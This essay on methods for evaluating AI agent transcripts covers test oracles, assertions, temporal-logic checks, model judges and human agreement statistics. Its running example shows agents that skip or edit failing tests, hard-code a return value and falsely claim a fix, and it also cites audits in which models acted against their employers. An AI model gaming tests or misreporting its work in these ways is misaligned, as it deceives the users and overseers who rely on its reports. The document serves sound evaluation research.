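Checking each run against a fixed claim avoids the problems of comparing runs with one another, but it requires a reliable way to tell whether the claim is true of a run. Software testers call any source of that verdict an oracle. The most practical oracle for recorded runs is an assertion, a condition that a program can check, such as whether a certain file is the same before and after the run. Once someone has written a finding as a set of assertions, anyone can test for it in thousands of runs.

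### The oracle problem

The survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term "test oracle" to William Howden in 1978. Finding an oracle can be hard because people often write a program to get an answer they don't already have. Elaine Weyuker drew attention to these "non-testable" programs in 1982. One remedy, which she developed with a colleague, is to have a second team write the same program independently and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, but two programs containing the same mistake could still produce matching outputs.

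Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a function D that takes a record of a test and returns true or false. For some records it may return nothing, because the oracle can't decide. They compare D with an imaginary oracle G that always gives the right answer:

- D is sound if D(a) implies G(a).
- D is complete if G(a) implies D(a).

An assertion for a finding is sound if it marks only runs that really show the behaviour, and complete if it marks all of them. A sound assertion causes no false merges and a complete one causes no false splits, but in general no oracle can be both sound and complete.

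Agents make the problem harder because a task rarely has a single right output. Huo and colleagues describe correctness for agents as "distributional rather than point-valued" and add that an answer suitable for a product manager may not suit a technical lead. An assertion has to allow for this variation and still catch real failures.

### What can serve as an oracle for an agent?

| Source of the verdict | In ordinary software | For an agent | Main weakness |
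|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | A formal description of correct output | Written rules, such as "don't edit the tests" | The rules may not cover the case |
| Earlier version | The output of the last release | How often the earlier agent succeeded or misbehaved | The earlier version may have been wrong |
| Relation between outputs | eᵃ × e⁻ᵃ = 1 | Renaming a variable shouldn't affect whether the agent edits the tests | Consistent errors pass |
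| Obvious failure | A crash | A crash, or endless repetition of one call | Many failures end normally |
| Person | A tester reads the output | A reviewer reads the transcript | Reading is slow, and reviewers disagree |

Specifications are often missing or out of date. The instructions in the skipped-test example don't forbid editing test files, so the agent in run C, which skipped the test and admitted it, arguably broke no rule. Anyone who wants to report tampering with tests has to define it first.

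Using an earlier version as the oracle assumes that the earlier version was right. Since agents vary, a single old run isn't enough. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing agents, compares success rates and counts a change as a regression if

p_new < p_old − δ

where δ is the largest drop that the tester will tolerate. If there are too few runs to tell, the verdict is "inconclusive". Old results also lose their authority when requirements change. If a team decides that agents may skip unreliable tests as long as they report it, run C is no longer a fault.

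Metamorphic testing is useful when testers don't know the right output but do know how two outputs should relate. A tester may not know e to the power 0.3 to ten decimal places, but multiplying it by e to the power −0.3 must give 1. A program that breaks this relation has a fault. But a program that always returns 1 would pass, so passing doesn't establish that the outputs are right.

For systems with random outputs, testers compare distributions instead of single results. Parikh's comparison of questions ending in "maybe?" and "right?" was in effect such a test, and it showed a problem without anyone having to define the ideal reply. Bhardwaj proposes relations for agents, including ones that reorder or slightly alter the input. An agent that switches off the failing test in every run would still satisfy all of these relations.

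None of the four example runs has an obvious failure. Each ends normally, with no failing tests in its last report. What counts as an obvious failure depends on the task. Barr and colleagues note that a crash can be the desired result in a system designed to find crashes. Similarly, an agent should expect a failing test near the start of a repair task.

### Turning a finding into assertions

Three assertions are enough to capture the important differences between the example runs. The third uses a held-out test, which the agent never saw. In the table, 1 means the assertion is true.

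| Assertion | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changed the test file | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The final message claims a fix | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A held-out test with new inputs fails | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two runs show the same finding if they agree on every assertion in the claim. The claim "the agent changed the test file and falsely claimed a fix" includes all three assertions, and only runs A and B match. Run B's extra test run and the word "flaky" affected several of the earlier measures, but they don't change the assertion results.

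The rule needs an adjustment for claims that contain "or". Runs A and D both fit the claim "the agent either changed the test or rigged the program", but each fits a different half. For such claims, the tester should check whether the whole claim is true of each run and then compare the answers.

Each assertion needs different evidence. A script can check the first by comparing the test file before and after the run. The third requires the program as the agent left it, which a transcript doesn't contain. A tester can often rebuild it by applying the recorded edits to the original files, if the agent changed nothing by other means. The new inputs must also trigger the original bug and have right answers other than 42, the fixed number that the agent wrote into the program in run D.

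The second assertion is about language, so it is the hardest to automate. A search for the word "fixed" would find the claims in A and D but miss "the issue is resolved" in B. It would also count "the bug is not fixed" as a claim of success. The tester can write a more careful rule or use a model judge.

### Checking the final state

The first and third assertions check only what a run leaves behind. Some benchmarks score agents this way. Huo and colleagues cite τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and OSWorld, in which agents operate a computer. For a task such as changing a flight, a tester can prepare a database that shows the correct booking and compare it with the one the agent leaves. The agent can reach that state by any route, and it can't pass just by telling the customer that it changed the flight.

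Ignoring the steps an agent took is a mistake when the procedure matters. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives the example of a medical agent that skips a required check for reasons not to give a treatment. Its recommendation may happen to be right, but the agent still did the job wrongly. In the flight example, an agent that never verified the customer's identity would leave the database in the same state as one that did.

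A final-state check is especially weak when the agent should change nothing. Suppose a customer asks for a refund the rules don't allow. The database should stay unchanged, so an agent that crashes on its first step passes just as one that politely refuses does.

The opposite error occurs when several end states are acceptable. If two flights suit the customer and the expected database contains only one of them, a strict comparison fails any run that books the other. Checking only the relevant facts, such as the route, the date and the fare limit, avoids this.

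To find out how an agent reached a state, testers need assertions about the transcript itself. Many developers look at transcripts in monitoring tools, but Huo and colleagues report that these developers rarely turn their checks into automated tests.

### Checking the order of events

Elkoussy and Perez developed a language for writing such tests. It extends linear temporal logic, a standard notation for conditions about what happens when. The record of a run is a list of tool calls, and call number i is

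cᵢ = (nᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ, i)

where n is the tool's name, a its arguments and r the result. The software checks the recorded list without running the agent again, so the same record always gets the same verdict. One of their examples is

G(search → F cite)

G means "at every step" and F means "at this step or a later one", so the formula requires every search to be followed by a citation, though not immediately. The sequence search, search, cite passes because the citation follows both searches. The sequence search, cite, search fails because no citation follows the last search. A run with no searches passes automatically.

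In the skipped-test example, the formula G(edit_file → F run_tests) requires the agent to run the tests at some point after every edit, and it is true of all four runs. The language also has a ready-made condition, Before(edit_file, run_tests), which checks only the first use of each tool. Run B fails this condition because the agent ran the tests once before it edited anything. People might describe both conditions as "the agent edits and then tests", but B satisfies only the first.

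Even the definition of the language is ambiguous. Elkoussy and Perez state in their appendix that basic conditions, such as whether the agent called a tool, apply to the whole record. Taken literally, this would let a citation made before the search satisfy the formula above, which contradicts their own explanation of it. Their benchmark uses separate conditions for order, so this shouldn't affect its results. But anyone writing such formulas should first test them on a few very short sequences with known answers.

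Formulas with F also need a complete run. If the harness stops an agent at a step limit just after a search, the citation may be missing only because the agent ran out of steps. Each formula applies to one run at a time, so it can't express a metamorphic relation between two runs.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on procedures that used simple arithmetic tools and found that a model can reach the right answer without following the procedure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94.4% of the time but met only 15.3% of the conditions on the overall order of calls. A test of final answers alone would have almost completely missed these ordering errors.

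Some of those violations were probably harmless, though. The software generated the conditions for each task from a single reference run. In one type of task, the agent gets a list of numbers, sends each to one of two tools depending on whether it is odd or even, and adds up the results. An agent that takes the numbers in a different order gets the same total but may call the tools in a different sequence and fail the check. Elkoussy and Perez don't measure how often their conditions reject acceptable runs, and they acknowledge they haven't studied how errors in the conditions affect the scores.

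The language also combines all the conditions into a compliance score, which is 1 minus the violated conditions' share of the total weight. The score is useful for ranking or training models but not for matching findings. A run that breaks one condition on order and a run that breaks one on the number of calls can get the same score, since both conditions can have a weight of 3. Comparing the results for each condition distinguishes these runs.

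### An assertion and a model judge on the same runs

In a second experiment, Elkoussy and Perez compared an assertion with a model judge. Three models answered questions about where a function or class was defined in 16 collections of Python code, which produced 1,917 usable runs. The assertion tested whether an answer was "grounded", meaning that every name, file path and number in it appeared in some tool's output. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the question, the full record and the answer, and decided whether the record supported every factual claim. It judged each run five times, and the researchers averaged the verdicts.

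The two methods agreed on 77.6% of the runs, but both rejected most answers. The assertion passed 20.9% as grounded and the judge passed 6.4%. Two unrelated methods with those pass rates would agree about 75.4% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore only 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The reported percentages imply roughly these counts:

| | Judge: supported | Judge: not supported |
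|---|---|---|
| Assertion: grounded | 47 | 354 |
| Assertion: not grounded | 76 | 1,440 |

About 76 of the 123 answers the judge accepted had failed the assertion, so the judge did not treat passing it as necessary. This contradicts Elkoussy and Perez's conclusion that the judge treated passing as necessary but not sufficient.

The experiment can't show which method was right more often, because it didn't include human verdicts. The assertion has at least one known fault. It automatically passes any answer with no names, paths or numbers, so it counts "I couldn't find it" as grounded. Passing is also poor evidence that an answer is correct, since about nine in ten of the answers that passed were incorrect, counting refusals as incorrect.

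The assertion may also have been too strict. With the ordinary prompt, none of the roughly 320 answers from Qwen3.5-397B passed, although half were correct. The researchers attribute this to the larger models answering from memory instead of from the files. This fits another of their results, that accuracy with this prompt fell from 52% on the most popular code to 24% on the least popular. But the zero pass rate could also have a more mundane cause. For example, if one tool call returns a folder name and another a file name, an agent might join them into a correct path that no tool had returned in full. Reading a few dozen of the failures would help settle the question.

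### How assertions mislead

People often write assertions after reading one striking transcript, and then include details that have nothing to do with the finding. Someone who had seen only run A might write these:

| Assertion based on run A | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text of the edit is exactly `@skip` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The first edit comes before the first test run | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
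| The final message contains "bug is fixed" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three are true of A and false of B, even though B shows the same behaviour. If the team used them as a regression test, the old fault could return in B's form unnoticed.

Loosening the assertions creates the opposite problem. "The agent edited a file and the last test run passed" is true of all four runs, but also of an honest repair.

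Even the better set of assertions from earlier is too loose for some claims. Suppose an agent tries to repair the program and succeeds for the inputs in the visible test, but doesn't realise that others still fail. It leaves the test file alone and says the bug is fixed, and the held-out test fails. The results are 0, 1, 1, the same as for run D, in which the agent rigged the program. Treating the two runs as one finding is right if the claim is that the agent wrongly reported a fix, but it is a false merge if the claim is that the agent faked one. Adding an assertion that the program returns the same value for every input would separate them.

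An assertion can also give the same result for unrelated reasons. The held-out test fails in A, B and C because the original bug is still there, and in D because the program returns a fixed number. It could also fail for a reason unrelated to the agent, such as a software package missing from the testing machine. The tester should then record "not checked" instead of 1, much as the definition by Barr and colleagues allows an oracle to give no verdict. Saving the error message with each result lets a reviewer see whether two failures had the same cause.

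Generating assertions automatically doesn't remove these problems. Daikon, a tool for ordinary software, starts with a long list of possible conditions, checks them against a program's runs on many inputs, and discards any that turn out false. It treats the rest as likely rules about the program, but Barr and colleagues report that these are often incorrect or irrelevant.

A few runs are not enough to rule out irrelevant conditions. If there are 100 of them, each true in half of all runs and independent of the others, about 50 remain after one run and about three after five. It takes around ten runs for the expected number to drop to 0.1. Real conditions are rarely independent, and many are true in far more than half of runs, so irrelevant ones can take many more runs to eliminate.

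People asked to remove the incorrect conditions may miss many of them. In a study of Java programs that Barr and colleagues cite, participants misclassified half of the incorrect conditions that Daikon had proposed.

### Testing the assertions on new runs

The best remedy is to test assertions on transcripts other than the ones used to write them. One person writes the assertions from a first set of transcripts, and others read a second set and label each run by hand. Comparing the assertions' results with these labels gives estimates of both kinds of error. For example, if the assertions mark 17 of the 20 runs that show the finding and 3 of the 20 that don't, they miss about 15% of real cases and wrongly include about 15% of the others. With so few runs, the true rates could be quite different.

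The second set should include near misses, such as run C and an honest repair. Without them, an assertion that is true of every run would get a perfect result. If the writer changes the assertions after reading the second set, that set is no longer an independent test, and the revised assertions need fresh runs.

Testers can also check the assertions by editing transcripts, with little extra work. If a tester replaces the closing message of run A with the one from run C, the assertion about claiming a fix should change from 1 to 0 and the other two should stay the same. If the assertion about claiming a fix doesn't change, it must depend on something other than the claim. This resembles mutation testing, in which programmers deliberately insert small faults and count how many their tests detect. Bhardwaj adapts it to agents by making small changes to the prompt, the tools, the model or the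 text the model receives.

Edited transcripts can only reveal problems the tester has thought of, whereas new runs may contain behaviour nobody expected. For example, an agent might leave the test file alone but change a settings file so that the test program ignores the test. The first assertion would then be 0, and the run would be grouped with D even though the agent had switched off the test. A better assertion would check whether the original failing test ran in the agent's last test run.

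## How reliably can a language model judge that two transcripts match?

Some questions about a run are hard to answer with a script, such as whether the agent told the user it had fixed the bug. Developers often give these questions to a language model, called a model judge. A pairwise judge reads two transcripts and decides whether they match. A rubric judge reads one transcript at a time and scores it against a written description of the behaviour (the rubric), and two runs match if both pass.

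### Comparing the two designs

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of transcripts. A set of n transcripts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 transcripts make 4,950 pairs. A pairwise judge reads two transcripts for each pair, or 9,900 in total, while a rubric judge reads each of the 100 transcripts once.

Comparing every pair among 100 runs takes 4,950 comparisons, and the cost depends on the length of the runs and the price of the judge. Bouchard and Chauhan paid about $0.002 for three comparisons of short customer-service transcripts, so 4,950 would cost about $3. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, had models judge long recordings of agents using a computer, at about 145,000 tokens per run. With their most expensive judge, scoring 100 such runs once would cost about $80, and comparing every pair about $8,000. Comparing one run with each of the others takes only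 99 comparisons, but the groups then depend on which run is chosen.

Pairwise verdicts can also contradict one another, as entailment labels can. A rubric judge avoids this by judging each run separately, but it may reach a different verdict if it judges the same run again. In preliminary experiments, the rubric judge in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a tool for testing how models behave, scored each transcript twice, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.75 to 0.85. A run near the pass mark could therefore pass once and fail the next time.

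The two designs also miss different things. A pairwise judge can detect a similarity that nobody thought to describe, such as two agents changing the same obscure settings file. A rubric judge would miss this unless the rubric mentioned it. A broad rubric can also group runs that differ. In the skipped-test example, a rubric about false claims of a fix would put run D with A and B. A pairwise judge needs clear instructions, because if the prompt doesn't define "match", one model may compare the agents' actions and another their closing messages.

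### A test of pairwise judging

Bouchard and Chauhan tested Gemini Flash-Lite as a pairwise judge on runs from five models, ranging from the small Qwen2.5-7B to MiniMax-M3. The models attempted 200 tool-use tasks from BFCL-v4 and 278 customer-service tasks from the retail, airline and telecom parts of τ²-bench. For each task, the judge compared a reference run with three further runs. The researchers define the trajectory equivalence rate as the share of these further runs that matched the reference.

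The judge saw only the two transcripts, with shortened tool results, and not the hidden task instructions or the official score. It was instructed to compare the runs' outcomes, not to assess whether they were correct. Under the prompt's rules, extra lookups and changes that the agent later reverses don't count. If neither agent resolves the request, the runs match only if they end in the same way, for example with both agents refusing for the same stated reason.

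In the skipped-test example, these rules would probably match A with B and leave C and D unmatched. C's closing message contradicts A's, and the agent in D changes a different file. None of the tool-call or entailment scores described earlier produced that grouping.

Bouchard and Chauhan checked the judge's accuracy on the retail and airline tasks, where software can test whether the database ends in the correct state. Two runs have the same database outcome if both reach that state, and different outcomes if only one does. Over 1,365 such pairs, the judge had a precision of 0.88 (88% of the pairs it matched were true matches) and a recall of 0.93 (it found 93% of the true matches). The check doesn't cover what the agents told the customer.

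Precision depends on how common true matches are, and here they were common. In a separate breakdown of the airline results, the judge matched 21% of pairs in which one run succeeded and the other failed, though almost none of those pairs should match. With the same error rates, in a collection of 1,000 pairs with 100 true matches, the judge would find 93 of the true matches and add 189 false ones, so precision would fall from 0.88 to 0.33. That estimate is probably too low for unrelated reports, which are easier to tell apart than two attempts at the same task, but precision should still be lower than 0.88 when duplicates are rare.

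Bouchard and Chauhan also had a larger model, Gemini Flash, judge the airline pairs again. The two judges agreed on 91% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Both are Gemini models, so they may make some of the same mistakes. The researchers didn't test a judge from another developer.

### Did the judge do better than simpler measures?

The judge's equivalence rate scored 0.686 on average as a predictor of success, between the scores given earlier for final messages (0.603) and the best action measure (0.705).

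The judge's best result was 0.868, for Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks. The judge was the strongest consistency measure for three of the five models on those tasks, but with only 50 tasks, none of its differences from the best alternative was clearly distinguishable from zero. There is therefore little evidence that having a model read both transcripts predicts success better than checking which tools appear in both.

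Predicting success is also a poor test of matching. Bouchard and Chauhan tried a baseline that counts an agent's turns and predicts that shorter runs succeed. It averages 0.66 across the customer-service settings, compared with 0.68 for the judge, even though two runs of the same length may have nothing else in common. The database check is much better evidence that the judge can recognise a match.

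### When both runs fail

On the telecom tasks mentioned earlier, where GPT-4o-mini succeeded only 11% of the time, the equivalence rate predicted success with a score of 0.342, worse than chance. A judge that was right about every pair could still produce such a score, because an agent can fail in the same way every time. If the agent transfers every difficult customer to a human colleague, all four runs of a difficult task match and the equivalence rate is 1. On an easier task that the agent solves half the time, the successful runs don't match the failed ones, so the rate is lower even though the agent succeeds more often.

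Bouchard and Chauhan's breakdown of the three customer-service datasets shows how often the judge matched each kind of pair:

| Outcome of the two runs | Pairs | Share the judge matched |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeeded | 1,219 | 95% |
| One succeeded and one failed | 1,029 | 22% |
| Both failed | 1,918 | 40% |

Tasks that an agent failed in all four runs had an average equivalence rate of 0.40, the same as tasks it solved in some runs but not others. The equivalence rate alone therefore couldn't distinguish the two groups.

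The database check had to leave out pairs in which neither run reached the correct state, because two wrong databases can be wrong in the same way or in different ways. About 45% of the retail and airline pairs therefore went unchecked, along with all the telecom pairs. Nobody knows whether the judge was right to match 40% of the failures. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to match findings, because findings usually describe failures.

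Comparing the two final databases with each other, instead of with the correct one, would cover many of the missing pairs. But runs can end in the same wrong state for different reasons. For example, two agents may both fail to change a booking, one because it misread the airline's rules and the other because its tool was broken. Given the prompt's question about outcomes, a judge could match these two runs, so a judge of failures should also receive the specific claim under investigation.

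### Petri and Petri Bloom

Petri looks for many kinds of misbehaviour at once. A researcher writes a short instruction, called a seed, such as a request to test whether a model will report wrongdoing by its employer. An auditor model then invents the company, its documents and the available tools, and talks with the model being tested. It can rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each of a list of dimensions, such as deceiving the user. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, has 38 dimensions, and its judge justifies each score by citing particular messages.

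The auditor's freedom helps researchers discover problems but makes runs hard to match. Because the auditor writes a new scenario each time, two runs from one seed can differ in the user's story, the documents and the amount of pressure on the model. In some of Anthropic's tests, models tried to expose their employer for activities that the documents described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. A run like that and one in which a model exposes fraud could both score 9 for whistleblowing, but they would be different findings because different conditions led to the behaviour.

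Anthropic advises against reading much into the absolute scores, because only a minority of the seed scenarios are designed to provoke any given behaviour, but it considers comparisons between models generally informative. The models being compared still need to be run on the same version of the scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes edits that made the scenarios more realistic. After the edits, several models took less unprompted initiative, probably because some of them missed opportunities that the new scenarios made less obvious. Someone comparing scores from before and after the edits could mistake this drop for a change in the models.

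Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* is better suited to measuring a known behaviour repeatedly. The researcher starts with a fixed definition, such as an assistant that secretly tries to make the user emotionally attached to it. A model turns the definition into scenarios and scoring dimensions, which the researcher can edit before the test. The judge then scores each run from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and also assesses how realistic the scenario was and whether the tested model seemed to detect that it was being tested.

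Petri Bloom is based on Bloom, an earlier Anthropic tool. Bloom reports an elicitation rate, which is the share of runs that score above a chosen threshold. Different starting settings produce different scenarios, so Meridian Labs asks researchers to cite the full configuration with their results. Two runs of the same saved scenario can still differ because the auditor improvises the user's messages and the tool results.

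According to the joshuaberkowitz.us blog post *How Bloom Is Transforming Automated Behavioral Evaluations for Frontier AI Models*, scores from Bloom's judge had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores. A high rank correlation means the judge and the people put the runs in a similar order, but they can still disagree about which runs pass. If a judge scored every run two points lower than people did, the correlation would be perfect, but with a pass mark of 7 the judge would fail every run that people had scored 7 or 8.

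### How well do rubric judges agree with people?

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) compared six rubric judges with people. The benchmark tests agents on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. Each task has 4 to 13 criteria, and the judge sees the agent's actions, a screenshot from each step and the final answer. Four people graded 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, each grading a share.

| Judge | Agreement with people (kappa) | Runs passed |
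|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.77 | 39% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.72 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67 | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 20% |

The full GPT-5.4 disagreed with the people and with every other judge. It wrongly passed only one run but rejected 27 that people had passed, more than half of the 52 implied by the reported counts. (One table gives a human pass rate of 35% instead of 41%, which doesn't fit the other figures.) GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller model from the same developer, did much better, so the most capable model available isn't necessarily a good judge.

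Even a good rubric judge can have trouble matching runs, because it has to judge both correctly. GPT-5.4 Mini, the benchmark's official judge, passed 44 of the 52 runs that people had passed, or 85%. If its errors are independent, it would pass both members of a genuine pair only 72% of the time and falsely split the other 28%. It also wrongly passed 8% of the other runs, so it would match a genuine pass with a genuine failure about 7% of the time. Bouchard and Chauhan's pairwise judge made fewer false splits (about 7%) but more false merges (about 21%). The tasks and questions were too different for these numbers to show which design is better, but requiring two passes does make false splits more likely.

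Agreement also depends on what the judge has to decide. GPT-5.4 Mini made no errors on 29 criteria about taps, selections and swipes. On criteria about what the agent reported or answered, it disagreed with people 15% of the time. Whether an agent admitted to skipping a test is one of these harder questions.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models with human labels for each step of a run. They scored the models using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "yes" and "no" answers and has a maximum of 100.

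| Question about a step | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | Second human |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Did the agent make progress towards it? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Was the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |

More reasoning helped the model recognise completed subgoals but made it worse at recognising infeasible ones. A tester who chose the reasoning setting by its average score would miss this decline. People labelled 15.3% of cases infeasible, while the model labelled 9.7% infeasible without reasoning and 5.1% with maximum reasoning.

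### What can distort a verdict?

Reversing the order of two transcripts shouldn't change whether they match. Bouchard and Chauhan told their judge that the order carried no information, but they don't report testing this by swapping the transcripts. Swapping did change some verdicts in the study of mathematical sentences discussed earlier. Running each comparison in both orders and marking disagreements as unclear would catch such cases, but it would require twice as many judgments.

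The length of a run may also affect the judge. In *iOSWorld*, the official judge's three errors on single-app tasks were all wrong passes, and its five errors on multi-app tasks were all wrong rejections. Multi-app runs were much longer, but the tasks were also harder, and eight errors are too few to separate the effects of length and difficulty. Shortening the transcripts is also risky because the missing text might include a test result that contradicts the agent's closing message.

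Judges may also favour models from their own developer. Anthropic found signs of this with GPT-5, which rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did, but was closer to those judges in its ratings of other developers' models. Without human labels, it isn't clear whether GPT-5 was too lenient or the other judges were too harsh. Jang and colleagues found no such favouritism. Gemini 3 Flash passed OpenAI's agents more often than GPT-5.4 Mini did, by 3 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 was stricter about its own runs than people were. Favouritism seems to depend on the judge and the question, so it needs testing each time.

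For Petri 2.0, Anthropic had three judges from different developers score every transcript. This reduces the influence of any one developer's bias, but an average can hide an outlier like GPT-5.4, so testers should also look at the separate scores.

Repeating the same judge deals with random variation only. If two scores from one judge have a correlation of r, the expected correlation between two averages of k scores each is

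kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a single judgment has a reliability of 0.8, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that the average of three judgments will have a reliability of about 0.92. But if the judge misunderstands the rubric in the same way every time, averaging will make the wrong answer look more reliable.

Anthropic noticed that judges sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned, even when the rubric told them not to, because they had found something else worth reporting. Adding separate scoring dimensions for "disappointing" behaviour and for transcripts that deserve attention sometimes reduced these errors. Anthropic also saw fewer invented details when the judge quoted relevant passages before writing its explanation. Both observations are informal, with no published error rates.

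Asking a judge about one fact at a time doesn't necessarily help if the judge can't see the rest of the run. Jang and colleagues tested a judge that looked at each step separately and counted a criterion as met if any step seemed to satisfy it. It wrongly accepted 188 criteria, compared with 79 for the judge that saw the whole run. For the skipped-test example, a safer method is to show the judge the full transcript and ask separately whether the agent disabled the test, whether it claimed a fix and whether it disclosed the skipped test, with a supporting quotation for each answer.

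A judge that works well on one agent may also do worse on another. The official *iOSWorld* judge agreed with people on 89% of the Claude Opus runs, but on 81% of 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini and 75% of 32 by Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic recommends checking a judge against a small set of manually reviewed transcripts before using it at scale. For matching findings, that set should come from the agent being investigated and include near misses, as with assertions.

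## When must people decide, and how far do they agree?

Human labels can show how often a model judge is wrong, but only if people agree on the labels. They agree well on some questions about transcripts and poorly on others. Several questions that matter for findings have no answer that software can look up.

One question people must decide is whether an agent meant to mislead. In run B, the agent calls the skipped test "flaky". A script can find the word, and a model judge can point out that the agent ran the tests only once before the edit, so it had no evidence that the result varied. Neither check shows whether the agent misjudged the test or was making an excuse. Its motive for skipping the test is just as unclear, because the tool calls would look the same whether it wanted to please the user or to finish sooner.

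People also have to decide whether a difference between two transcripts matters for the claim they are investigating. For example, the word "flaky" appearing in only one transcript would matter for a claim about invented excuses.

The description of a finding can be wrong too. Suppose a report says that an agent deletes failing tests, when it actually skips them. An assertion that checks for deleted tests will be false for every new run, and the team will conclude that the fault is gone. Someone who reads a few of the runs would probably notice the mistake.

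A language model can produce an answer to any of these questions, but there is often no independent fact to compare it with. The usual check is therefore whether informed people who read the transcripts separately reach the same conclusion.

### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Suppose two annotators read the same 100 pairs of transcripts and label each pair "same" or "different". They agree on 90 pairs, labeling 10 "same" and 80 "different". They disagree on the other 10, where each annotator labels five "same". Their raw agreement is 0.90.

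Cohen's kappa, which appeared in earlier sections, corrects this figure for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each annotator used the labels equally often but assigned them at random. Each annotator said "same" 15 times and "different" 85 times, so

pₑ = 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745

κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61

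A kappa of 0 would mean no more agreement than chance would produce. The same raw agreement can give very different kappas, depending on how common matches are:

| Both say "same" | Both say "different" | Split evenly | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 80 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 89 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

In the last row, at least one annotator saw a match in 11 pairs, but they agreed on only one of them. Someone who labelled every pair "different" without reading it would agree with either annotator on 94 pairs, which is more than they agreed with each other. Raw agreement is therefore a poor measure for rare behaviours, which many findings describe. (Elkoussy and Perez's comparison of an assertion with a model judge showed the same pattern.)

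The last column shows Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa that, with two labels, estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "same" labels. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) bases its main reliability test on AC1 because kappa can be low when one label dominates, even if a judge rarely contradicts itself. But AC1 rises down the table as the annotators get worse at agreeing on matches. It can be high because contradictions are rare overall, even when people don't reliably recognise a rare behaviour. Publishing the counts lets readers check both overall agreement and agreement on matches.

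### How far do people agree about agents' transcripts?

People can agree well on whether an agent did its job. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, tested agents on tasks that combine images with tools, such as filling a shopping cart from product photographs. Three experts independently labelled the same 100 runs, and their kappa was 0.78. By majority vote they passed 44% of the runs, so neither label was rare. If each expert passed about that share, any two of them agreed on roughly 89% of runs. That is slightly less than the 90% in the worked example, where kappa was only 0.61.

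In the same study, a second model judge assessed whether the simulated user had behaved coherently. It agreed with people 77% of the time, but its kappa was lower than that raw figure might suggest because the simulated user seldom failed.

Describing how an agent worked is harder than deciding whether it succeeded. Song and colleagues asked three people to label 17 runs on 23 aspects of behaviour, such as when the agent asked the user questions. Each aspect had a definition, a fixed list of labels and a rule about which evidence to use. All three chose the same label in 47.3% of cases, only two agreed in 45.8%, and all three differed in 6.9%.

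Average agreement between two people was 0.63, and kappa was 0.61. That kappa is probably too high, because the researchers calculated it over the labels for all 23 aspects together, which makes chance agreement only about 4% and leaves kappa close to the raw agreement. An annotator deciding on one aspect chooses among about five labels, not the full set of more than a hundred. If people used five labels equally often, they would agree 20% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.53. It would be lower if some labels were more common than others.

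The written rules left room for judgement. For example, when comparing how certain an agent's conclusion sounded, annotators were supposed to ignore hedges that didn't change the degree of certainty, so they had to decide which hedges did.

Agreement was much lower in Zhao, Gao and colleagues' *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026). One person and one model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled 56 steps from eight runs. They selected passages in each step and assigned them to groups such as planning, retrieval and evaluation. Kappa was 0.30 overall and ranged by group from 0.43 for retrieval to −0.16 for evaluation.

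A negative kappa means less agreement than chance would produce. The person labeled seven steps as evaluation and the model labeled nine, and the reported kappa implies that they never gave that label to the same step. Their raw agreement was still 71%, because both left most steps unmarked. The average overlap between the two sets of labels fell from 0.36 for the broad groups to 0.27 for their subdivisions.

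Only one person annotated the sample, so it isn't clear whether the model misused sensible categories or whether a second person would have disagreed with the first just as much. The sample is also very small. Zhao and colleagues used the model to label almost a million steps. Averages over that many labels may still reveal differences between models, but the labels look too unreliable for deciding whether two particular runs match.

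*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes both good and poor conditions for comparison. The benchmark tests whether phone agents act on a user's preferences and ask about anything they can't know. On concrete criteria, such as whether a restaurant booking had the right time, a model judge agreed with people at a kappa of 0.89. This doesn't measure agreement between people, since two annotators each labelled a different set of 50 runs.

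The researchers also wanted to compare the individual pieces of information that agents requested. They called this comparison "not well-defined" because people and the judge could divide the same message into different numbers of requests. Instead, the researchers compared how many unnecessary requests people and the judge counted, and got a kappa of 0.82. Equal counts are weaker evidence of agreement, because two readers can each count one unnecessary request but have different requests in mind.

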